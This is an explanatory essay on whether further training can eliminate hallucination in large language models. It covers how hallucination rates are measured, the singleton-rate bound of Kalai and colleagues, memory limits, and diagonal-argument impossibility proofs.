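# Whether further training can eliminate hallucination in large language models, and why unwritten background knowledge may be hard to learn

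## What is a hallucination, and what would it mean to eliminate it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is correct, but they sometimes give an invented date, book title or court ruling in the same tone as a well-known fact. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood that a model states as if it were true.

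*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can download. The researchers asked it for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts in May 2025, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. A reader who asked only once would have seen nothing in the answer to suggest it was wrong.

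Hallucinations have become rarer since the first chatbots. People still disagree about whether further training can eliminate them, partly because people mean different things by "training", "hallucination" and "eliminate".

### How developers train a model

Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and run it through a neural network, which is a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the connections slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and uses billions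 or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A base model continues text. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will produce a date, because a date normally follows such words. If the birthday appeared often enough in the training text, the date will probably be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody has labelled the sentences in that text true or false. The model learns what people write, so it learns what is true only to the extent that people write it.

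Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or code runs. Developers can also use post-training to teach abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

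"Further training" can mean more text, which may add facts, or more post-training, which may teach a model when to decline to answer. Some also hope that either kind will supply background knowledge, which people take for granted when they understand and judge what others say, and rarely write down. Success at one of these goals would not guarantee success at the others.

### Which errors count

*Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) traces the word to machine translation, where researchers used it for output that read well in the target language but was detached from the source sentence. Chatbots often have no source sentence, and the word has since come to cover many kinds of mistake. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences, and found that only 35% defined it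 as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

Kim and colleagues argue that "I don't know" should never count as a hallucination, because the reader can see that the answer is missing, whereas a confident falsehood gives no sign that it needs checking. That seems right, and it affects how we read older results, because counting every failure to answer as a hallucination makes a cautious model look worse than it is.

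Errors about the world also differ from errors about a document that the user has supplied. In Brunello's example, a document gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and the model misreads it and replies that the tower is 1,083 metres tall. With Kalai's birthday, the model had no document and could use only what it had learned in training. Many papers call the misreading "intrinsic" and the invented fact "extrinsic". Errors about the world are the main subject here, though misread documents become a problem again once a model can search.

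Reasoning errors have a different cause. Brunello gives the example of a man who has ten apples, sells four, eats half of the rest and buys two more. The model correctly calculates that three are left after he eats, but then writes that there are six and ends with eight instead of five. The question contained every fact the model needed, so more facts would not have helped. Writing out more steps sometimes helps. Kalai and colleagues report that in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one.

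A model can also repeat a falsehood that many people believe and have written down. The error is then in the training text, and the model has learned it correctly. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, do not count this as hallucination, because the output agrees with the training data. They therefore regard TruthfulQA, a widely used test that catches models repeating human falsehoods, as a test of factual accuracy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, likewise separate misconceptions from confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next, when only the random numbers used to choose its words have changed. Kalai's three birthdays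 look like confabulations. A misconception tends to come out the same every time, and developers can try to correct it by cleaning the text or by post-training against it, but cleaning cannot supply a fact that the text never contained.

A grader who checks an answer against a key can tell that it is wrong, but not whether the error is a learned misconception or an arbitrary one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their own tests include both kinds, and published hallucination rates probably do too.

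It is also harder than it sounds to establish that a model lacks a fact. Kim and colleagues took questions that two fairly small models had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wording, instructions and settings. For 62% of the questions, at least one retry produced the right answer, though this may overstate what the models knew, since one correct answer among many tries was enough. For another 36%, the models gave confident wrong answers on every try. Some of this false confidence depended on the prompt. When the researchers told the models they could say "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, because the models then admitted uncertainty at least once on most of those questions.

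### How researchers measure it

Suppose we ask a model a set of questions with known answers. Each response is correct, wrong or an abstention. The usual measures are accuracy, which is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and the error rate, which is the share it answers wrongly. A third measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

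This definition of the hallucination rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics from law to software. The models have no search tool, and their instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Another model then gives each response one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0 million" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. A response that professes ignorance and then offers two candidate names, one of them right, also counts as not attempted. The formula, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* keeps for the current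 version, is:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The firm also publishes a net score: correct answers minus incorrect answers, as a percentage of all questions. It runs from −100 to 100.

Three invented models show how far the measures can diverge. Each faces the same 100 questions, and none of the answers is partially correct.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
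|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Declined | 10 | 48 | 94 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Error rate | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 4% | about 1% |
| Net score | 30 | 48 | 4 |

Model A missed 40 questions and gave wrong answers to 30 of them, so its hallucination rate is 75%. Model B missed 50 and gave wrong answers to two. Model C missed 95 and gave one wrong answer, so it has the lowest hallucination rate and the lowest error rate of the three. But it attempts only six questions in a hundred, which makes it nearly useless.

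The net score ranks Model B first and Model C last, which is closer to what a user would want. But it has a weakness too. A model that declined every question would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to declining every question.

A very reliable model can also have a high hallucination rate. A model that gave 98 right answers and two wrong ones, with no abstentions, would have a hallucination rate of 100% and an error rate of 2%. Learning more does not necessarily lower the hallucination rate. If Model A learned half of the answers it lacks, and its wrong answers and abstentions both halved, its error rate would drop to 15% but its hallucination rate would stay at 75%. The hallucination rate mostly reflects how readily a model declines to answer, while the error rate also depends on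 what the model knows.

Researchers use the term "hallucination rate" for different formulas. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted, which gives 33% for Model A, 4% for Model B and 17% for Model C. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the birthday paper, uses the term for the plain error rate. A reported rate of 30%, 33% or 75% could therefore describe the same model on the same test.

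Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated forecaster can still be a poor one, for example by giving the yearly average every morning. A calibrated model can likewise produce many falsehoods, because if it answers whenever it is 70% sure, about three in ten of the answers at that level will be wrong. Calibration does provide a usable signal for when to abstain, and this need not take great ability. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be in its answer.

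### Four meanings of "eliminate"

When people claim that training can or cannot eliminate hallucination, they may have any of four outcomes in mind.

1. No wrong answers on any question. The model answers whatever people ask and is never wrong. OpenAI rules this out on the ground that some real questions have no answer that anyone could work out from the available information. A birthday that appears in no record is one such case.

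2. No wrong answers, because the model abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues show that this is possible in principle with a deliberately crude design: a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. For a general-purpose model the demand is much harder to meet, since being sure would have to guarantee being right. A well-calibrated model that answered only when it was at least 99% confident could still be wrong in up to one answer in a hundred.

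3. A rate too low to matter. How low that is depends on the use. In their 2026 paper Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which costs little, with a false capacity limit for an elevator. It depends on volume too. One wrong answer in ten thousand sounds negligible, but a service that gives ten million answers a day would put out a thousand falsehoods daily.

4. A low rate without loss of useful answers. This adds a condition that Model C fails, so a low error rate has to come with a figure for accuracy. Bang and colleagues check for the loss directly by counting false refusals, cases where a model declines a question although the answer is in Wikipedia and so very likely in its training data. Model B meets the condition only in part: compared with Model A it gives 28 fewer wrong answers, but also ten fewer right ones. To meet it in full, a model would need Model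 A's 60 right answers together with Model B's two wrong ones.

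## Why does a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

Text from the internet contains many errors, and a model that learns from it will repeat some of them. But in a 2025 preprint, and then in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues proved that a model pretrained only on true statements should still make some things up, and they estimated how often.

They built on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved a simpler version of the theorem. Kalai and Vempala distinguish predicting text from producing it. They imagine a post saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People write many posts like this, so a good predictor should treat them as likely, and a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But if a model writes such a post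 from scratch, the lunch is almost certainly fictional, because only a small fraction of plausible lunches actually happened.

Some models never make errors. One that always replies "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that only copies out random training documents, but both are bad at predicting new text. A perfect predictor would also make no errors, but it would need an impossible amount of training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to prove that learning to predict text well from a large but finite amount of it leads to errors.

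### How writing relates to judging

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" relates writing to the easier task of deciding whether a finished text is valid, which it calls the "Is-It-Valid" problem. This is a yes-or-no classification problem, like telling pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, and learning theorists already understand why classifiers fail at some problems of this kind.

The set-up assumes a finite collection of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, with "I don't know" counted as valid. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. A coin toss determines the source of each test item. Heads means the item is drawn from the same source as the training text, which by assumption contains no errors, and tails means it is an error picked at random from E. The classifier has to label each item as valid or as an error, and blind guessing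 gets half of them wrong.

A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, and to label it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any language model:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the error rate, which is the probability that the model writes a text in E. A biography with one false date counts the same as a biography with ten.
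- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly under the cut-off rule.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model labels valid. δ is the gap between how often the model writes one of them and how often one turns up in the training source.

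The proof treats two kinds of labelling mistake separately. The first is labelling an error valid, which happens when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so a mislabelled error is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. The second is rejecting a valid text, which happens when the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. If δ is small, texts at or below this cut-off together make up about the same share of the model's output as of the training source. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output in this group, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the group's output must be errors.

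If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. That label is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that guesses at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

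Now suppose the model always replies "I don't know", although the training source always gives a date. The model makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because the training source never contains that reply, which makes δ equal to 1. So a model can avoid errors about facts it has not seen only by writing differently from the text it learned from.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining discourages that difference. Suppose the texts above the cut-off make up 70% of the training source but only 60% of what the model writes. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce cross-entropy, the usual pretraining objective. Cross-entropy penalises a model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the text that actually occurred. Kalai and colleagues show that this adjustment initially reduces the penalty at a rate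 of exactly δ. So if the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment, δ must be close to zero once small adjustments no longer help.

This requirement is modest, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite having learned nothing from its training data. Developers could also check directly whether a model meets it, by counting how many training texts and how many generated texts lie above the cut-off.

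OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 provide some evidence from a real model. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, and it matched less closely afterwards. But the theorem is about calibration in free writing, which, as Kalai and Vempala point out, is different from calibration on a multiple-choice test. For free writing, the case for a small δ rests mainly on the argument about the training objective.

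### Facts that follow no pattern

When δ is small, a base model's error rate depends on how hard it is to tell valid texts from errors. This is easy for spelling, because a model that has seen enough English can reject "Greatings" even if it has never seen that misspelling. Kalai and Vempala give an example from arithmetic, 572 < 120523. A model can get this right without having seen those two numbers together, because it can learn how to compare numbers from other cases. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about regularities like these.

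Birthdays are different, because knowing a million other people's birthdays does not help you predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. In their mathematical version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the answers to other questions. The training text contains either that answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know."

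The proof by Kalai and colleagues starts from the fact that if an answer never appeared in training, it cannot have influenced the model. We can therefore imagine drawing that answer at random after training has finished. No algorithm can predict such a draw better than chance, so a bigger network or a better training method would make no difference.

To estimate how often such unseen facts come up, the theorem uses the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next item will be new as the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. This is because if we took each item out of the sample in turn and compared it with the remaining items, only those that occur once would be new.

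In a sample of ten statements about birthdays, six might give Einstein's, two a second person's, and one each a third and fourth person's. The singleton rate is the share of statements that are the only one about their subject, here 2/10, or 20%. This means there is about a 20% chance that the next statement will concern someone new, although a sample this small would make the estimate very rough. The share of people who appear only once is a different figure, here two of four, or 50%. The common summary that "20% of birthday facts appear once" conflates the two figures.

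The theorem uses singletons only to help estimate how often the model will encounter a fact that was not in its training data. A model with perfect memory would get the singletons themselves right. Real models often fail to memorise a fact that appears only once in their training data, which would add to the errors.

### The singleton bound and the birthday example

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, whatever algorithm trains the model:

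err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, which leaves out abstentions, and N is the number of training examples. min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and the 2 above it counts the two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for sampling error, since the singleton rate is only an estimate, and it shrinks as N grows.

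For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and δ = 0, the results are:

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for sampling | Lower bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none (the formula is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure is an approximation for large samples. The formula gives a minimum of only 8% with a million examples, and just under 20% even with unlimited data. N counts only examples of the relevant kind of fact, and a corpus with trillions of words could contain far fewer statements about birthdays.

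The theorem also has an upper bound, which shows that the estimate is not much too low. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer it sees. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training source does on that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples its error rate would be at most about 20%. So in this example, the calibrated model with the fewest errors would be wrong between 18% and 20% of the time.

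The same algorithm illustrates why adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem. The model would learn how often writers answer a given question with "I don't know", which depends on what the writers know. It would still guess the rest of the time.

The 20% figure also depends on people asking about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Users would see fewer errors if they asked mostly about celebrities and more if they asked about private individuals. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the questions come from a different source than the training examples.

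The singleton rate varies greatly with the kind of fact. Training text mentions most countries' capitals many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. A birth date in an obituary or a detail from the notes of a town meeting may appear only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of posts about who ate what and where are singletons. A larger corpus does not necessarily lower the rate, because in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that occur exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

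### Errors that the singleton rate cannot explain

Invented references to books and articles were among the best-known hallucinations of the early chatbots, even though the singleton rate for references should be low. Authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and indexes and other papers mention it again. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate, but something else must cause many errors.

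One possibility is that the model is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Whether the prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only the words "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A similar problem helps explain the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which DeepSeek's models receive as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters.

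Limited memory may also explain some of the invented references. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has seen every true fact in a collection and only has to tell those facts from false claims. The facts follow no pattern, and the model has too little memory to store them all perfectly. Guo and Li prove that, under the usual training penalty, the model makes the best use of its memory by giving every fact the same high confidence and giving some false claims that confidence too, rather than by forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of everything.

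With b bits of memory per fact, the model accepts about 1 in 2^b false claims as true, so ten bits per fact would let through roughly one in a thousand. Since there may be millions of false claims for every true one, the model could still accept thousands of false claims per fact. Raising the confidence threshold would not help in this idealised case, because any threshold that excluded these claims would also exclude the facts.

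Guo and Li tested this by training very small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks were as confident about some strings outside the list as about those on it. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained model, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The trade-off between memory and errors was about the same for both, so the model's earlier training did not noticeably improve the trade-off. These experiments tested recognition in small models, and it is uncertain how much of the problem in today's largest models comes from a shortage of memory. But they show how a model trained on every real reference could still confidently accept one that does not exist.

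Kalai and colleagues list three further causes:

- False training text. A base model may learn a popular misconception as readily as a truth.
- Unfamiliar questions. A model may have seen few questions like "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" and give the answer that would suit a more ordinary comparison.
- Computational hardness. If someone asks a model to decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, no feasible amount of computation will find the answer. The model can still avoid an error by abstaining.

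More true text could help with the first two, but it would do nothing about the third and little for a model that cannot represent the task.

### Does the singleton rate predict errors in practice?

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on this question in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They call singletons "monofacts". Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published it in 2026.

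Miao and Kearns first experimented with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and controlled how often records were repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The singleton rate alone would suggest a rise twice as steep, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate in these models.

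They then fine-tuned four language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less.

Miao and Kearns also made some models less calibrated on purpose by repeating a small share of the training examples. In one run with the smaller T5 model, where the singleton rate was about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each in the last part of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%. They attribute the drop to the model becoming overconfident about what it had learned well, so that less of its output consisted of guesses. However, the model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving without the repetition.

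The result depended on the type of model. With GPT-2, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8–10%. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to what developers could achieve. The experiments still support the theory's main claim that singletons and calibration both affect hallucination.

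Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, used a more modern model and less arbitrary facts. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements and desired properties. They defined a singleton as a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training data, and tested the model on materials held back from the same database. As the singleton rate rose, the model produced more false formulas, as the theory predicts, but also more correct formulas that were not in the training data.

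The original theory cannot account for such discoveries because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In chemistry, some unseen formulas are more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a class of candidates that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If each has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them should make one discovery for every falsehood. This seems to describe much scientific knowledge better than a strict division between rules and arbitrary facts. It also means that a model that never risked a falsehood would miss discoveries.

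They also tested the role of calibration by training on the same data three or five times over. Calibration error then increased with the singleton rate, and extra singletons no longer led to more discoveries. But they measured the link with hallucination in only one model and one field. None of these experiments measured the singleton rate of a full pretraining corpus, and developers of commercial models rarely release the data outsiders would need to measure it.

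### What post-training can change

The theorem's prediction applies to base models. In post-training, developers can reward something other than close imitation of the training text, so δ no longer has to be small. A model trained to reply "I don't know" wherever it would otherwise pick one of 365 dates at random would have a large δ and make no errors about unseen birthdays. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated.

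Here, the calibration measure δ compares what a model writes with what its training source contains. A weather forecaster's calibration instead concerns how well the forecaster judges the chance of being right. A model could judge its own chances perfectly and still have a large δ because it uses that judgment to abstain.

Making δ large does not by itself prevent falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied uncalibrated models in Kalai and Vempala's original setting. They assume that true statements are rare and that nothing in the training text distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it will fall on falsehoods, because there are far more of them. If it concentrates its probability on a few, those will probably be false too. So a model that ever makes statements that are not in its training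 text will almost certainly produce some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated.

To avoid this, a model would have to limit itself to statements it has already seen, which could include "I don't know". That would be a reasonable policy for birthdays but a bad one for arithmetic or chemistry, where a useful model has to go beyond its examples. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also doesn't hold in those subjects.

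Post-training therefore has to teach a model to respond differently to different questions. For arbitrary facts, the model needs some way to distinguish what it has learned from what merely sounds right. Guo and Li's result suggests that a model with too little memory will make this distinction imperfectly. Kalai and colleagues put more of the blame on benchmarks, most of which give a model no credit for admitting that it does not know.

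## Have theorems shown that hallucination can never be eliminated?

The singleton bound applies to base models, and a model can avoid it if post-training teaches it to abstain. Some researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. Whether they have succeeded depends on what "eliminate" means. It could mean that the model gives no wrong answers to any question, that it avoids wrong answers by abstaining when unsure, that it hallucinates too rarely to matter, or that it hallucinates rarely without giving fewer useful answers.

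### The diagonal argument

The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Because truth is hard to define for real language, the proof replaces the real world with a formal one consisting of a function, f, that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input. The function is computable, meaning that a computer program can work out all its values. A language model is also a computable function, and it learns from a growing set of inputs paired with their correct outputs. Xu and colleagues define a model as hallucinating with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

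This definition of hallucination covers much more than plausible falsehoods. A single wrong answer across infinitely many inputs is enough for a model to count as hallucinating, and an arithmetic error counts as much as an invented court ruling.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are only three models and three questions, and every answer is a whole number.

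| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **1** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 2 |

We choose the correct answers by going down the diagonal, in bold, and adding 1 to each number. Model 1 is then wrong on question 1, because the correct answer is one more than Model 1's answer. Model 2 is wrong on question 2 for the same reason, and Model 3 is wrong on question 3. The models can still be right on other questions, as Model 3 is on question 1.

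The full proof does this with an endless list of models and an endless list of questions. Each stage of a model's training is a separate entry in the list of models, so longer training does not help. The list can include models far larger than today's, as long as a computer program could generate the whole list.

A second version of the proof makes every model in the endless list wrong on infinitely many questions. The correct answer to question 2 now has to differ from the answers of both Model 1 and Model 2, the correct answer to question 3 has to differ from those of Models 1, 2 and 3, and so on. In the table, the correct answers could be 5, 10 and 3. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, and Model 2 is wrong on every question from the second onwards.

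### What the diagonal argument assumes

In both versions, we chose the correct answers after seeing the models' answers. So the proof shows that for every model there is a possible world in which it makes errors. It does not show that the model makes errors in our world, where the facts do not depend on its answers. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but the function on which a model fails may still be one that nobody cares about.

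Their list of hard problems is more convincing. One task is to list every string of n characters that uses only two letters. There are 2^n of these, which for n = 50 is more than a quadrillion. The computing time of current models grows much more slowly than 2^n as the input gets longer, so they must fail once n is large enough, even with extra layers or training data. Another task is to decide whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, follows from another. No computer program can do this correctly in every case. These tasks have correct answers in our world, so they do rule out a model that answers every question correctly.

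A model could still decline such questions. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from the one correct output. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world, but this again leaves open whether it will hallucinate in ours.

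The proof also gives no error rate. In the second version, the thousandth model on the list is certain to be wrong only from question 1,000 onwards, and people might rarely ask those questions. Later stages of a model's training are further down the list, so their guaranteed errors start later. The diagonal argument therefore does not rule out three of the four outcomes: a model that avoids errors by abstaining, an error rate too low to matter, and a low error rate with no loss of useful answers.

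### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample to claims that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a crude system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is correct, the system never gives a false answer. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

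A diagonal argument could still construct a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11, but the designers of a calculator already know the rule for addition and do not have to infer it from a finite list of examples. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply when a model receives information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a calculator.

The counterexample shows that a system can avoid all errors by abstaining, but not that such a system could be as useful as a chatbot. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in some subjects there is a limit to how many questions an error-free system can answer.

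In a formal theory of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and, as Kurt Gödel discovered, some have neither. No program can reply to every statement in a finite time if it must say yes when there is a proof and no when there is a disproof, even if it may abstain on the rest. If such a program existed, the statements to which it said yes would form a computable set that included everything provable and nothing disprovable, and logicians had shown by 1958 that there is no such set.

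We could instead write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof or a disproof. It would never give a wrong answer, but it would run forever on statements that have neither. If we made it abstain after an hour, it would sometimes abstain on statements whose proofs take longer than that to find.

The limit does not apply to some subjects, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can settle every statement. Where the limit does apply, no system can answer every question that has an answer without making errors. Imamura does not estimate how many useful answers an error-free system would have to withhold, and the theorem does not rule out such a system answering nearly all the questions that people actually ask. Nor does it rule out an error rate that is low but above zero.

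### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that there is a single set of correct answers on which every language model makes infinitely many errors. They also show that the probability of an error can still be made as close to zero as we like.

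Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that got the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong would be wrong on infinitely many questions, but it would give a wrong answer to only about one in a million questions asked.

The theorem requires the training questions to come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask, and every training answer to be acceptable. Under those conditions, enough training data will very probably bring the error rate below any chosen target above zero. The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores each training question with its answer and gives a blank reply to anything else. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question users ask.

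In the worst case, the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 2 × 10^24 strings as long as "What is language?", which has 17 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions about language. They do not think practical models need so much data, because real language has much structure. They argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument does not explain it. That seems right, but it does not tell us how low an error rate developers can reach with the data they have.

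The theorem also depends on how we treat blank replies. Suzuki and colleagues count a blank as a hallucination unless it happens to be an acceptable answer. If we count it as an abstention, the Rote Memorizer never hallucinates, even with very little data, because every answer it has stored is acceptable. More data only makes it abstain less often. On this reading, the theorem shows that a system can avoid errors while losing very few useful answers, if it has enough clean data of the right kind.

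This is consistent with Das and Srivastava's conclusion that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination, because their result is about models that make statements absent from their training data, and the Rote Memorizer never does. They also define truth by the source of the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, any statement not in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

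### Consistency and breadth

Most useful models go beyond their training text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study whether a model can do this without making errors. They define a language as any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements about some subject. An adversary secretly picks a language from a possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one at a time, leaving none out. After each one, an algorithm must produce a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it is never told whether that string belongs to the language. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings belong to the language.

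Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, in general, no algorithm can work out which language the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can nevertheless always learn to produce valid new strings. So a model can go beyond its examples and still eventually stop making errors, though it may have to limit itself to a small part of the language.

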